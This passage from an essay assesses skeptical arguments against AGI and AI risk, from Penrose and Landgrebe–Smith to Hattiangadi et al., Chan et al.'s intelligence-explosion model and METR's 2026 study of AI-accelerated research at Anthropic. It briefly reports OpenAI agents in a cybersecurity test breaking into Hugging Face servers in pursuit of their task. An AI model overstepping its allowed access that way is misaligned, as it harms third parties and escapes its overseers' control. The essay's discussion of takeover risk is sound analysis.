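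Even if the argument worked, it would show only that no computer can reproduce all of human mathematical insight, not that computers are harmless. A program that cannot establish its own Gödel sentence might still be better than any person at hacking or military strategy. Penrose also attributed the missing ability to physical processes in the brain that no computer can simulate, which leaves open whether people could build some other device that uses the same physics.

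### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make the most sweeping recent case. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so their argument does not depend on a soul or on unknown forces. It runs as follows:

- An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
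- The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (the brain and central nervous system) in software.
- To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behavior.
- Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- Therefore AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, and a review by Simon (2023) lists seven features of the systems they mean. One is drivenness, meaning that the system has a reliable supply of energy and so does not generally settle into equilibrium. Another is context-dependence, since the boundary between the system and its environment keeps changing. A third is chaos, meaning that small differences at the start can grow into large ones later. In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, Landgrebe and Smith put the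 climate in the same class as the brain.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three kinds of impossibility. Something is technically impossible if today's technology cannot do it, and their example is controlled nuclear fusion that yields more energy than it consumes. It is physically impossible if it would break the laws of physics. It is mathematically impossible if no solution can exist, as with the halting problem, the task of writing one program that decides whether any given program will ever stop. They argue mainly that AGI is mathematically impossible, so they do not expect faster computers or more research to help. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and argue that getting around the obstacle would take a mathematical discovery more far-reaching than calculus. They also write that engineers will never match the general cognitive performance even of crows.

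The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that Landgrebe and Smith had shown only a practical impossibility, given current mathematical techniques, and not a logical one. Their comparison with perpetual motion does not fully answer him. A well-tested law of physics forbids perpetual motion, whereas their case against AGI rests partly on the fact that Feynman and Heisenberg did not expect the necessary mathematical advance and that nobody has a promising proposal today. This is a reason for pessimism about the mathematics of the near future, but it does not show that AGI can never be built.

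Simon focused on approximation. Nobody disputes that most complex systems, including three bodies moving under gravity, can't be solved exactly, and scientists use approximations instead. Good approximations are harder to find for more chaotic systems. But Simon was right to call Landgrebe and Smith's position "extremely ambitious", because they have to rule out every approximation that would be good enough to build AGI.

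The unpredictability of brains does not by itself show that emulation must fail. An emulated brain would have to reason about as well as the person it copies, but it would not have to predict what that person will say next Tuesday. Similarly, meteorologists can simulate realistic weather even though they cannot say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon three months from now. Even a perfect copy of a living brain would soon diverge from the original because brains are chaotic, and neither would be any less intelligent for it.

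The second premise is weaker still. Landgrebe and Smith accept that methods like those behind AlphaGo, the Go program mentioned earlier, can outperform humans, and its engineers needed no model of a Go player's brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such methods work only in confined settings governed entirely by rules, and they reject other routes to AGI in later chapters. But the difficulty of modelling the brain is no objection to those routes, so the case against them has to rest on the difficulty of modelling the world, which is also full of complex systems.

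Simon reads the argument this way, as the claim that AGI would require an adequate model of either the brain or the complex systems around it. A natural reply to the second half is that people deal with the weather, markets and one another every day without an adequate mathematical model of any of them, and a machine would only have to do as well. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that brains do this by means that no computation can reproduce, but that is close to what they set out to prove, so they cannot use it as a premise.

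Unlike Lucas and Penrose, Landgrebe and Smith apply their argument directly to the danger from AI, and advise anyone who fears an immortal machine dictator to "relax." They argue that machine intelligence could run away only if a machine could design a more intelligent one. At least in the early stages, this machine would need human help, so it would have to communicate persuasively with people in pursuit of very complicated goals. They argue that only an AGI could do this, and that AGI is impossible.

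Even if AGI in Landgrebe and Smith's sense is impossible, the step about persuasion is doubtful. Large language models, which learn from text without any model of a speaker's brain, can already hold long conversations and argue for a position. This falls short of mastering language as Landgrebe and Smith understand it, but getting people to help may not require mastery, particularly if those people are employees who already want the machine to improve.

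If the whole argument were sound, it would therefore rule out emulated human minds, any other machine with human-level general intelligence, and the kind of intelligence explosion Good described. This is the broadest conclusion of any argument in this section. It would not rule out machines that are very powerful within limits. Landgrebe and Smith expect such machines and call themselves "fervent optimists" about them. Whether these machines could cause a catastrophe is a separate question.

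### Learning human behavior from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a narrower claim and offer a theorem to support it. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so some program could in principle reproduce it, but they deny that anyone could find that program in practice, at least in the next few decades.

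They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with a behavior b that a person might display in it, both written as strings of zeros and ones. The data contain no errors and no bias, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

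Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviors and B_s is the set of behaviors that are human-like in situation s, so |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behavior at random. n is the length of a situation in bits, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

This is a very low bar. Suppose there are only two possible behaviors, one of them human-like, so guessing succeeds half the time. With situations 1,000 bits long and a margin of 1/n, a program passes if it gets 50.1% right. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to find such a program with probability δ(n), which may be as small as the margin.

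Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable, specifically NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists believe none exists. An efficient method is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Without one, Dr. Ingenia might succeed in trivial situations, but the time and data she needs would become astronomical as the situations approached the complexity of real life.

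The proof is by contradiction and uses another problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives sample strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no program within the length limit does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to tell which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

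Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Anyone could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance by giving the method the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviors, testing the programs it produces on fresh samples, and repeating this several times. If the best program does clearly better than chance, a perfect program must exist. If none does, the labels are almost certainly unpredictable. An efficient learning method would therefore give an efficient solution to a problem that has none, so no such method exists.

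From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like in casual tests but fails rigorous ones. They apply the result to single capacities such as language or reasoning as well as to whole minds. They also deny that engineers could get around it by having machines learn the capacities one at a time, since putting the pieces together would then be intractable.

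*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Michael Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the proof mistakenly changes the meaning of D. D begins as the distribution of human behavior, but later stands for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof needs the second meaning because the labelled strings in Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behavior very well might still fail on those strings. It then couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

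Human behavior is far from arbitrary. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and the scenes that people respond to have the regular structure of natural images. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. SAT is hard in general but easy for formulas in which each clause contains at most two variables, so showing that a particular formula is hard requires looking at that formula.

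He also shows that the proof would establish too much. The mathematics stays the same if we replace "human behavior" with "the correct labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The proof would then show that no one can efficiently train a program to classify those photographs, but researchers have been doing this since 2012. It would even apply to sorting images into darker and brighter ones by average intensity.

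Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because Dr. Ingenia's conditions are easier than any real engineer's. Perfect data do make the problem easier, but a method that must handle every distribution faces a much harder problem than one that must handle only human behaviour, so the result gives no bound on the real task. Guerzhoy adds that the proof establishes only that some efficiently computable functions cannot be learned from examples, which has long been known.

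One way to try to repair the proof is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including scrambling procedures designed to be unlearnable, so human behavior must contain some unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy answers that the learning problem may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps people write down. If the data omit those steps, a failure to learn may not matter. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, so an AI's failure to do so hardly counts against it. A repaired proof would also need to define human-like behavior precisely and account for some learning methods being especially well suited to some kinds of data, as convolutional neural networks are to images.

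Guerzhoy's objection is decisive against the theorem as a result about human minds, but he does not claim to have shown that learning human behavior from data is tractable, and it may yet turn out not to be. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue, more modestly, against the claim that AGI is inevitable. They are right that nobody has proved this, but someone who rejects inevitability can still put P(B) at 90%.

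A repaired theorem would also have little bearing on danger, because Dr. Ingenia's program succeeds by doing what a person might do. A Go program would get no credit for a brilliant move that no human would consider. The theorem would rule out only human-like systems trained on data. Even if every trained system deviates from human behavior in countless situations, as van Rooij and colleagues expect, some could be far better than people at tasks that bring power.

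### Whether general intelligence is one quantity

The skeptics discussed so far accept the idea of AGI but deny that anyone can build it. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, objects to the idea itself in *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025). He argues that "general" intelligence is not a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing. He considers AGI an illusion that distracts governments from the real problems of digital technology, and he rejects extinction risk as a basis for policy.

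There are good reasons to accept the first step. People are good at different things, and so are machines. A calculator is better than any mathematician at arithmetic but can do nothing else, so the question of how intelligent it is overall has no sensible answer. Calling a machine "a thousand times smarter than a human" assumes a scale that nobody has defined. If no such scale exists, a forecast that machines will move steadily up it and pass us at a certain date has no clear meaning.

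But the risk argument does not need a single scale of intelligence. If abilities such as persuasion, programming and military planning are scored separately, there may be no right way to combine the scores, and then many pairs of agents cannot be ranked. A machine that scores higher than every human on every ability would still rank above them, however the abilities are weighted. Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability likewise requires superiority only at some powerful tasks, not general intelligence.

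The objection has more force against an intelligence explosion, which does seem to need such a scale. Chalmers anticipated it in 2010, writing that his proportionality thesis need only hold for some capacity G, such as skill at AI research, provided that some other capacity we care about tends to rise with it. This version avoids any universal measure of intelligence, but someone still has to show that a capacity like G exists and that the abilities that would make a machine dangerous tend to rise with it, a requirement the original wording partly hid. A machine could become very good at designing machine-learning systems, for example, without becoming any better at politics.

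Mueller's second step, from the concept to policy, is therefore weaker than his first. If his argument is right, "AGI" is a poor term for laws or treaties, because officials could not tell when a system qualified. His argument would also undermine estimates of P(B) that never define B. But it would not rule out human-like minds or systems trained on data. To overpower humanity, a machine would need a particular set of abilities, whether or not they amounted to general intelligence.

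### The brain as an existence proof

People who believe AGI can be built answer claims that it is impossible by pointing out that general intelligence already exists. The human brain is made of ordinary matter, and it can learn to do mathematics, run a company or write a novel. The laws of physics must therefore allow some arrangement of matter to have general intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a comparison with flight, writing that birds, bats and insects "clearly demonstrated the possibility" of heavier-than-air flight before people achieved it (quoted in Shulman and Bostrom 2012, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*).

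This argument refutes the view that matter cannot produce general intelligence. But Landgrebe and Smith, van Rooij and colleagues, and Penrose all accept that the brain is physical. Van Rooij and colleagues also accept that it computes, which Penrose denies. The argument needs a further premise to show that a digital computer could have general intelligence, usually that a computer can simulate any physical process closely enough to reproduce what it does. That premise is widely believed, but the existence of the brain is not evidence for it.

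The comparison with flight also helps the case that AGI can be built. Aircraft do not flap their wings, and the first engineers to build them had no mathematical model of a bird's muscles and nerves. If intelligence can likewise be achieved by a method other than nature's, then Landgrebe and Smith are wrong that emulation is the only route, but the two sides disagree about whether it can.

The brain also proves only that human-level intelligence is possible, not that machines could be more capable than people. Someone might reasonably suspect that evolution did not stop at the highest level physics allows, but this is an inference.

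### What evolution's success shows

AGI could be physically possible but so hard to build that P(B) is very close to zero. Moravec and Chalmers therefore also argued that, since evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should build AGI before long. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in this inference.

The argument that AGI is feasible because evolution produced intelligence may be weakened by an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain situations contain anyone to observe them. Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. In the first, intelligence is not hard to evolve and appears on most planets that have life. In the second, it takes extraordinary luck and appears on only one such planet in 10^1000. Under both hypotheses, everyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. The fact that evolution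 produced us may therefore be no evidence of how hard it was. If the second hypothesis is true, engineers searching for a design for intelligence might need the same extraordinary luck.

How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. If you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms, how likely is it that the coin landed heads?

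Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers you belong to. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that your existence favors hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times likelier at the outset, which exactly cancels the other effect, so the probability of heads is 50%.

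SIA all but rules out the hypothesis that intelligence evolved through extraordinary luck. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so SIA favors easy evolution by a factor of about 10^1000, which no ordinary evidence could outweigh. Many people would take this as a reason to distrust SIA rather than as evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom note that SIA has other startling implications. For example, anyone who gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

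Under SSA, the mere existence of human intelligence is uninformative, so the evidence has to come from facts that the selection effect does not guarantee. One such fact is that clever animals evolved outside our line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still developed memory, tool use and visual communication independently, as did other lineages, including elephants and the crow family. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Our existence did not require octopuses or crows to become intelligent, so these cases are evidence that the step from simple nervous systems to fairly sophisticated minds is not extremely hard.

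The evidence from these animals leaves several gaps. They all inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and the evolution of neurons might have been the unlikely step. Their brains might also work in ways that could never extend to human-level thought, much as a chess program cannot be extended to medicine. No other species alive today has reached the human level, although Shulman and Bostrom point out that the first species to do so may prevent others from following.

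The timing of evolution provides a second source of evidence. A step in evolution is "hard" if it would typically take longer than the planet stays habitable. If intelligence needs n hard steps in sequence and a planet completes them all within its habitable period T, the probability that it has finished by an earlier time t is roughly (t/T)^n. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have about 1.1 billion habitable years left. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. With a hundred steps, the formula gives less than one in a billion. So the path to intelligence probably did not contain hundreds of hard steps, and very likely no more than one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

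This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. Among planets that succeed, a step with odds of one in a thousand and a step with odds of one in a trillion take about the same time on average, because a planet can succeed only if both happen quickly. A single extremely unlikely event early in the history of life would therefore fit the record.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider whether engineers could rerun evolution on computers. They estimate that simulating the nervous systems of all animals over a billion years, in one year of computing, would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 managed 10^16. At the rate they cite, a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years, another century would add about fifteen factors of ten, just enough to reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, for instance by selecting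 only for intelligence and not also for resistance to parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether avoiding that waste would reduce the computation needed by five factors of ten or twenty-five.

They conclude that the selection effect does not destroy the evolutionary argument. SIA supports the argument strongly, and SSA gives it mixed and perhaps moderate support, so the history of life should still make human-level AI seem somewhat more feasible. Citing evolution as proof that engineers will soon succeed is an overstatement, though a much smaller one than citing the selection effect as proof that they will fail.

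Even if intelligence evolved only through extraordinary luck, P(B) would not be zero. Such luck would mean that a design for intelligence is hard to find from scratch, but engineers have billions of working examples to study. Brain emulation would copy the design directly, and machine learning from human text and behavior might copy some of what the design produces. To conclude from evolutionary luck that AGI is impossible, a skeptic also has to rule out both kinds of copying. That would take a better argument against emulation than Landgrebe and Smith have given, and a theorem like that of van Rooij and colleagues that applies to actual human behavior.

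## The view that nobody knows how to build AGI, so the risk is negligible for now

Many skeptics accept that AGI is possible but argue that nobody knows how to build it and that nothing suggests anyone soon will. They therefore put P(B) close to zero for the next several years.

Six philosophers and computer scientists made this case in November 2026 in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi et al., 2026). They were responding to a wave of warnings that began in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned over safety. They argue that any rational estimate of P(doom) should be "minuscule", but that the race to build AGI uses so much energy that it could hasten catastrophic climate change, which they consider the bigger threat.

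### The argument from the missing route

The argument about AGI has six steps:

1. The case for a significant P(doom) rests on the expectation that companies will soon build AGI.
2. Nobody can give a precise roadmap to AGI, because nobody knows how to build it. Anyone who knew would have done it already.
3. People who expect AGI soon must therefore be counting on AI systems to find the way by themselves.
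4. There is no evidence that this is even remotely likely. Writing and debugging code is not enough, and if people don't know how to build machines more intelligent than themselves, there is no reason to think their machines will.
5. So the claim that AGI is near is pure speculation.
6. So any rational estimate of P(doom) is vanishingly small.

The first step limits the conclusion to the near future. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could accept every later step and still put the risk this century at 10%. The first step also assumes that AI short of AGI could not cause the catastrophe, which a later section discusses.

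The second step doesn't follow, because people can know how to build something years before they manage to build it. The physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out in 1940 how a uranium bomb could work, and it took five more years to produce enough enriched uranium for one. Still, it may be true that nobody knows how to build AGI, since no developer has published a plan that other experts regard as sure to work. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, go further and deny that "AGI" refers to any particular imminent technology. If the term is that vague, nobody can plan how to build AGI, but nobody can calculate that the chance of building it is tiny either.

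The fourth step relies on the doubtful principle that people cannot build machines that discover things people have not. Engineers develop most of a modern AI system's abilities through a training process instead of writing them by hand, often without understanding the result. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, builds his case for superintelligence on this kind of progress. He writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. His argument does not require a theory of intelligence, but it gives no date, and a skeptic who expects the series to level off will not accept the extrapolation.

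Machines have also reportedly found things that experts had missed. In *AI #196*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in a language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof stands, the principle is false at least for mathematics. Designing an AGI may be a different kind of problem, because no program can check a proposed design the way it checks a proof.

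Hattiangadi and colleagues have a second argument, which does not depend on feasibility. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and many commentators said the agents had "gone rogue". Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that the agents had no intentions. OpenAI had trained them to persist, removed many safeguards and supervised them badly, and the agents found an unintended way to do their task. This is a danger skeptic's argument, but it is incomplete because a system that pursues a task in unintended ways could do great damage whether or not it has intentions.

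### What Chan and colleagues actually claim

The third step is directed at a September 2026 paper by 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask what happens if AI takes over the research and development (R&D) that produces better AI. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

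The paper is more cautious than Hattiangadi and colleagues suggest. They say it predicts full automation of AI research by 2028, followed rapidly by an explosion. The paper says that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. It expects much more automation within a few years and says people should take the possibility of full automation in that time seriously. It argues that automation *could* trigger an explosion, and calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

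Hattiangadi and colleagues also object that the paper does not rigorously specify how research must progress for an explosion to follow, and that bottlenecks could appear anywhere. But Chan and colleagues discuss four kinds of bottleneck: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as training runs that last three months or more. For diminishing returns they give an exact condition. They model software progress as

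dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of effective research labor. The exponent λ measures how much extra labor speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because better software means more or better automated researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and if λ is smaller, progress slows. The outcome therefore depends on whether the ratio r = λ/β is above or below 1.

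Chan and colleagues take their values from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. On average λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

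These estimates are uncertain, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The 90% intervals for r reach down to 0.73, 0.38 and 1.07, so in two of the three subfields progress could fade even after full automation. The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew quickly, which may have inflated r. Nobody knows whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an explosion. Toby Ord gives a mathematical reason for caution in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He finds that growth toward a vertical asymptote is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, though growth can still be faster than exponential without one.

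Hattiangadi and colleagues are right that the paper contains no blueprint for AGI, but wrong that there is no evidence that AI systems might help to find one. The paper describes a mechanism, gives a condition for it to work, and presents data that support the condition but do not establish it.

### From "highly uncertain" to "vanishingly slim"

After listing possible bottlenecks, Hattiangadi and colleagues conclude that the claim that AGI is near is "highly uncertain". Three paragraphs later they conclude that any rational estimate of doom should be "vanishingly slim". Someone who is highly uncertain whether it will rain should carry an umbrella, because they are far from sure of a dry day. To get from the first conclusion to the second, Hattiangadi and colleagues need a reason to think that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, and the fact that nobody has shown it is coming is not such a reason.

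Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. A skeptic can use the second remark against the 10% figure, but it counts equally against the claim that the only rational figure is minuscule.

The best defense of the low figure begins with the bottlenecks. Hattiangadi and colleagues name six areas where progress might stall: model architecture, hardware, data, training environments, the science of cognition, and some area that nobody has considered. If each independently has a 50% chance of blocking AGI until after 2030, the chance that none of them does is 1.6%. For that chance to fall to one in a thousand, each would need about a 68% chance of blocking AGI. That position is coherent, but the article gives no grounds for numbers like these. The assumption of independence is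 also questionable, since AI systems that were good at research might help with all six at once.

Failed predictions also support this view. Good's forecast for the twentieth century was wrong, and so was Herbert Simon's. Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* describes the "AI winters" of the 1970s and early 1990s, when funding dried up and research stalled, and suggests that another could follow.

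Laplace's rule of succession is one crude way to turn this record into a probability. After n failures in a row, the rule puts the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts at m/(n + m + 1). Counting each year from 1956, when the field got its name, to 2026 as a failed attempt gives n = 70. The chance of AGI in the next four years is then 4/75, or 5.3%, and in the next ten it is 12%. The rule ignores everything about AI except that nobody has built AGI yet, but seventy years of failure do not make success by 2030 vanishingly unlikely. Multiplying the 5.3% by Carlsmith's implied conditional risk of 7.9% gives an overall risk of about 0.4%. That is small, though many people would hesitate to call a 0.4% risk of humanity's permanent disempowerment minuscule.

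The best objection is that not knowing how to build something is weak evidence that nobody will find a way. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell recounts how Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Rutherford was a leading authority on the atom, and he was right that nobody knew a way at the time. But Russell picked this case because of how it ended, and other cases have gone differently. Physicists have worked on fusion power for some seventy years, and no commercial plant exists.

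The fact that nobody knows how to build AGI is some evidence that it won't arrive soon, and Bayes' theorem shows how much. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that AGI will arrive by 2030. They think the chance that nobody could describe how to build it four years ahead is 50% if it is coming by then and 95% if it is not. Learning that nobody can describe how to build it lowers their estimate to about 12%. To lower it to 0.1%, this lack of knowledge would have to be 250 times as likely if AGI is not coming by 2030 as if it is. That ratio would make sense if people always knew how to build a technology years before they built it, but machine learning has repeatedly produced abilities that its developers had not planned.

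### Overpopulation on Mars

In another version of the view, the danger is real in principle but too distant to deserve attention. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who has led AI work at Google and Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars.

Russell gave two answers in *Human Compatible*. He argued first that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers saw an asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would propose waiting until the year before impact to start work. He also argued that Ng chose the wrong comparison, because companies were already spending heavily on making AI more capable, while nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars. Russell thought a closer parallel would be a plan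 to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

Neither answer raises P(B). Russell himself thought that AGI still required several conceptual breakthroughs. He disputes that "not soon" implies "not worth working on", because that depends on how long preparation takes. His second answer has become stronger since 2019. Chan and colleagues write that AI companies are now spending more, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined. Spending on that scale does not prove that AGI is near, but it weakens the comparison with overpopulation on Mars.

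Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, is skeptical of the predicted timing but still worries about how AI developers behave. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes his reply to Coxon's warning in September 2026 that AI could cause human extinction. Marcus disagreed about the timing and thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do anytime soon, but he found Coxon's account of dangerous thinking inside two leading companies disconcerting and plausible. This combination of skepticism and worry puts his position closer to Russell's than to Ng's.

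### Ten hurdles multiplied together

Hattiangadi and colleagues give no calculation for their low estimate. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders had published one three years earlier, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They set a high bar, counting only AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They then listed ten hurdles and estimated the chance of clearing each by 2043, given that AI had cleared the earlier ones. The last column below compares each hurdle with developments up to late 2026:

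| Hurdle | 2023 estimate | Later developments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invent algorithms for AGI | 60% | Much progress |
| Make AGI learn faster than humans do | 40% | Progress in some fields |
| Bring running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | Much progress |
| Invent and scale cheap, capable robots | 60% | Little bearing |
| Massively scale chips and power | 46% | Heavy investment |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | More pressure to slow down |
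| Avoid delay caused by AI itself | 90% | Serious incidents |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | Little bearing |
| Avoid derailment by pandemic | 90% | Little bearing |
| Avoid derailment by economic depression | 95% | Little bearing |

The ten numbers multiply to 0.4%. The third lowers the result most, and later evidence has probably undermined it most. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the task. They also calculate that if expert-level AI researchers cost as much to run as today's systems, one developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least two million of them. But the first AGI might cost far more to run than current models.

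On algorithms, Chan and colleagues say that in 2023 the best systems could complete only tasks lasting seconds, and that they now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days. Learning has improved unevenly. In mathematics and programming, a model can make many attempts and quickly get feedback on which ones worked, but in biology the feedback may be slow, noisy or expensive. Regulation and AI-caused delay may have become bigger hurdles, because the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents have led to calls for a slowdown.

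Setting the first three hurdles to 100% raises the total from 0.4% to 10.4%. Setting them to 90%, 80% and 70% gives 5.2%, thirteen times the original estimate. The total remains low because the other seven hurdles are also uncertain. Anyone who accepts the method and the remaining numbers can therefore acknowledge all of AI's progress since 2023 and still doubt that transformative AGI will arrive by 2043.

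One reason to distrust the remaining numbers is that the chance of avoiding a war or pandemic depends on how long the wait is. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 38% chance of avoiding all five of their derailments for twenty years. At the same yearly rates, the chance of avoiding them for five years is 78%, so if the technical hurdles are cleared early, derailment also becomes less likely. Ignoring this dependence is the failure to condition properly that Yudkowsky warned about.

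The second reason is that "less than 1%" is an estimate for an economic transformation, so a skeptic cannot simply use it as P(B) in an argument about danger. A machine might be able to overpower humanity without being able to fix a roof or being cheaper than a human worker. If the requirements for cost, robots and mass production are removed, the other seven original estimates multiply to 9%. That figure is not the probability of a catastrophe, and it may be too high even as the probability of a dangerous system, because an expensive AI without robots would have few copies and little ability to act in the physical world.

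### How near AGI looked in late 2026

Hattiangadi and colleagues published their article on 4 November 2026. The next day METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, where METR's staff had spent eleven weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said the true multiple might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

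The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the estimate. With models from all developers included, the multiple falls to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

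Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

METR's findings on bottlenecks bear on Hattiangadi and colleagues' argument. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following twelve months. But it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the study and said it had no confidence in this conclusion, as Infobae notes. Unknown bottlenecks therefore remain a reasonable ground for doubt, though METR looked for them with unusual access and found none.

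Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, draws a much stronger conclusion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger boost to research labor. Training compute is growing no faster than it was, so software must be improving roughly two to three times as fast as before. Software progress needs both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor gets the boost, labor has to increase by the square of the speedup, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. If that boost keeps compounding, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

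Cotra notes that her figure matches informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered those polls very weak evidence. Her calculation also assumes that labor and computing power matter equally. If labor mattered more, the same overall progress would imply a smaller boost.

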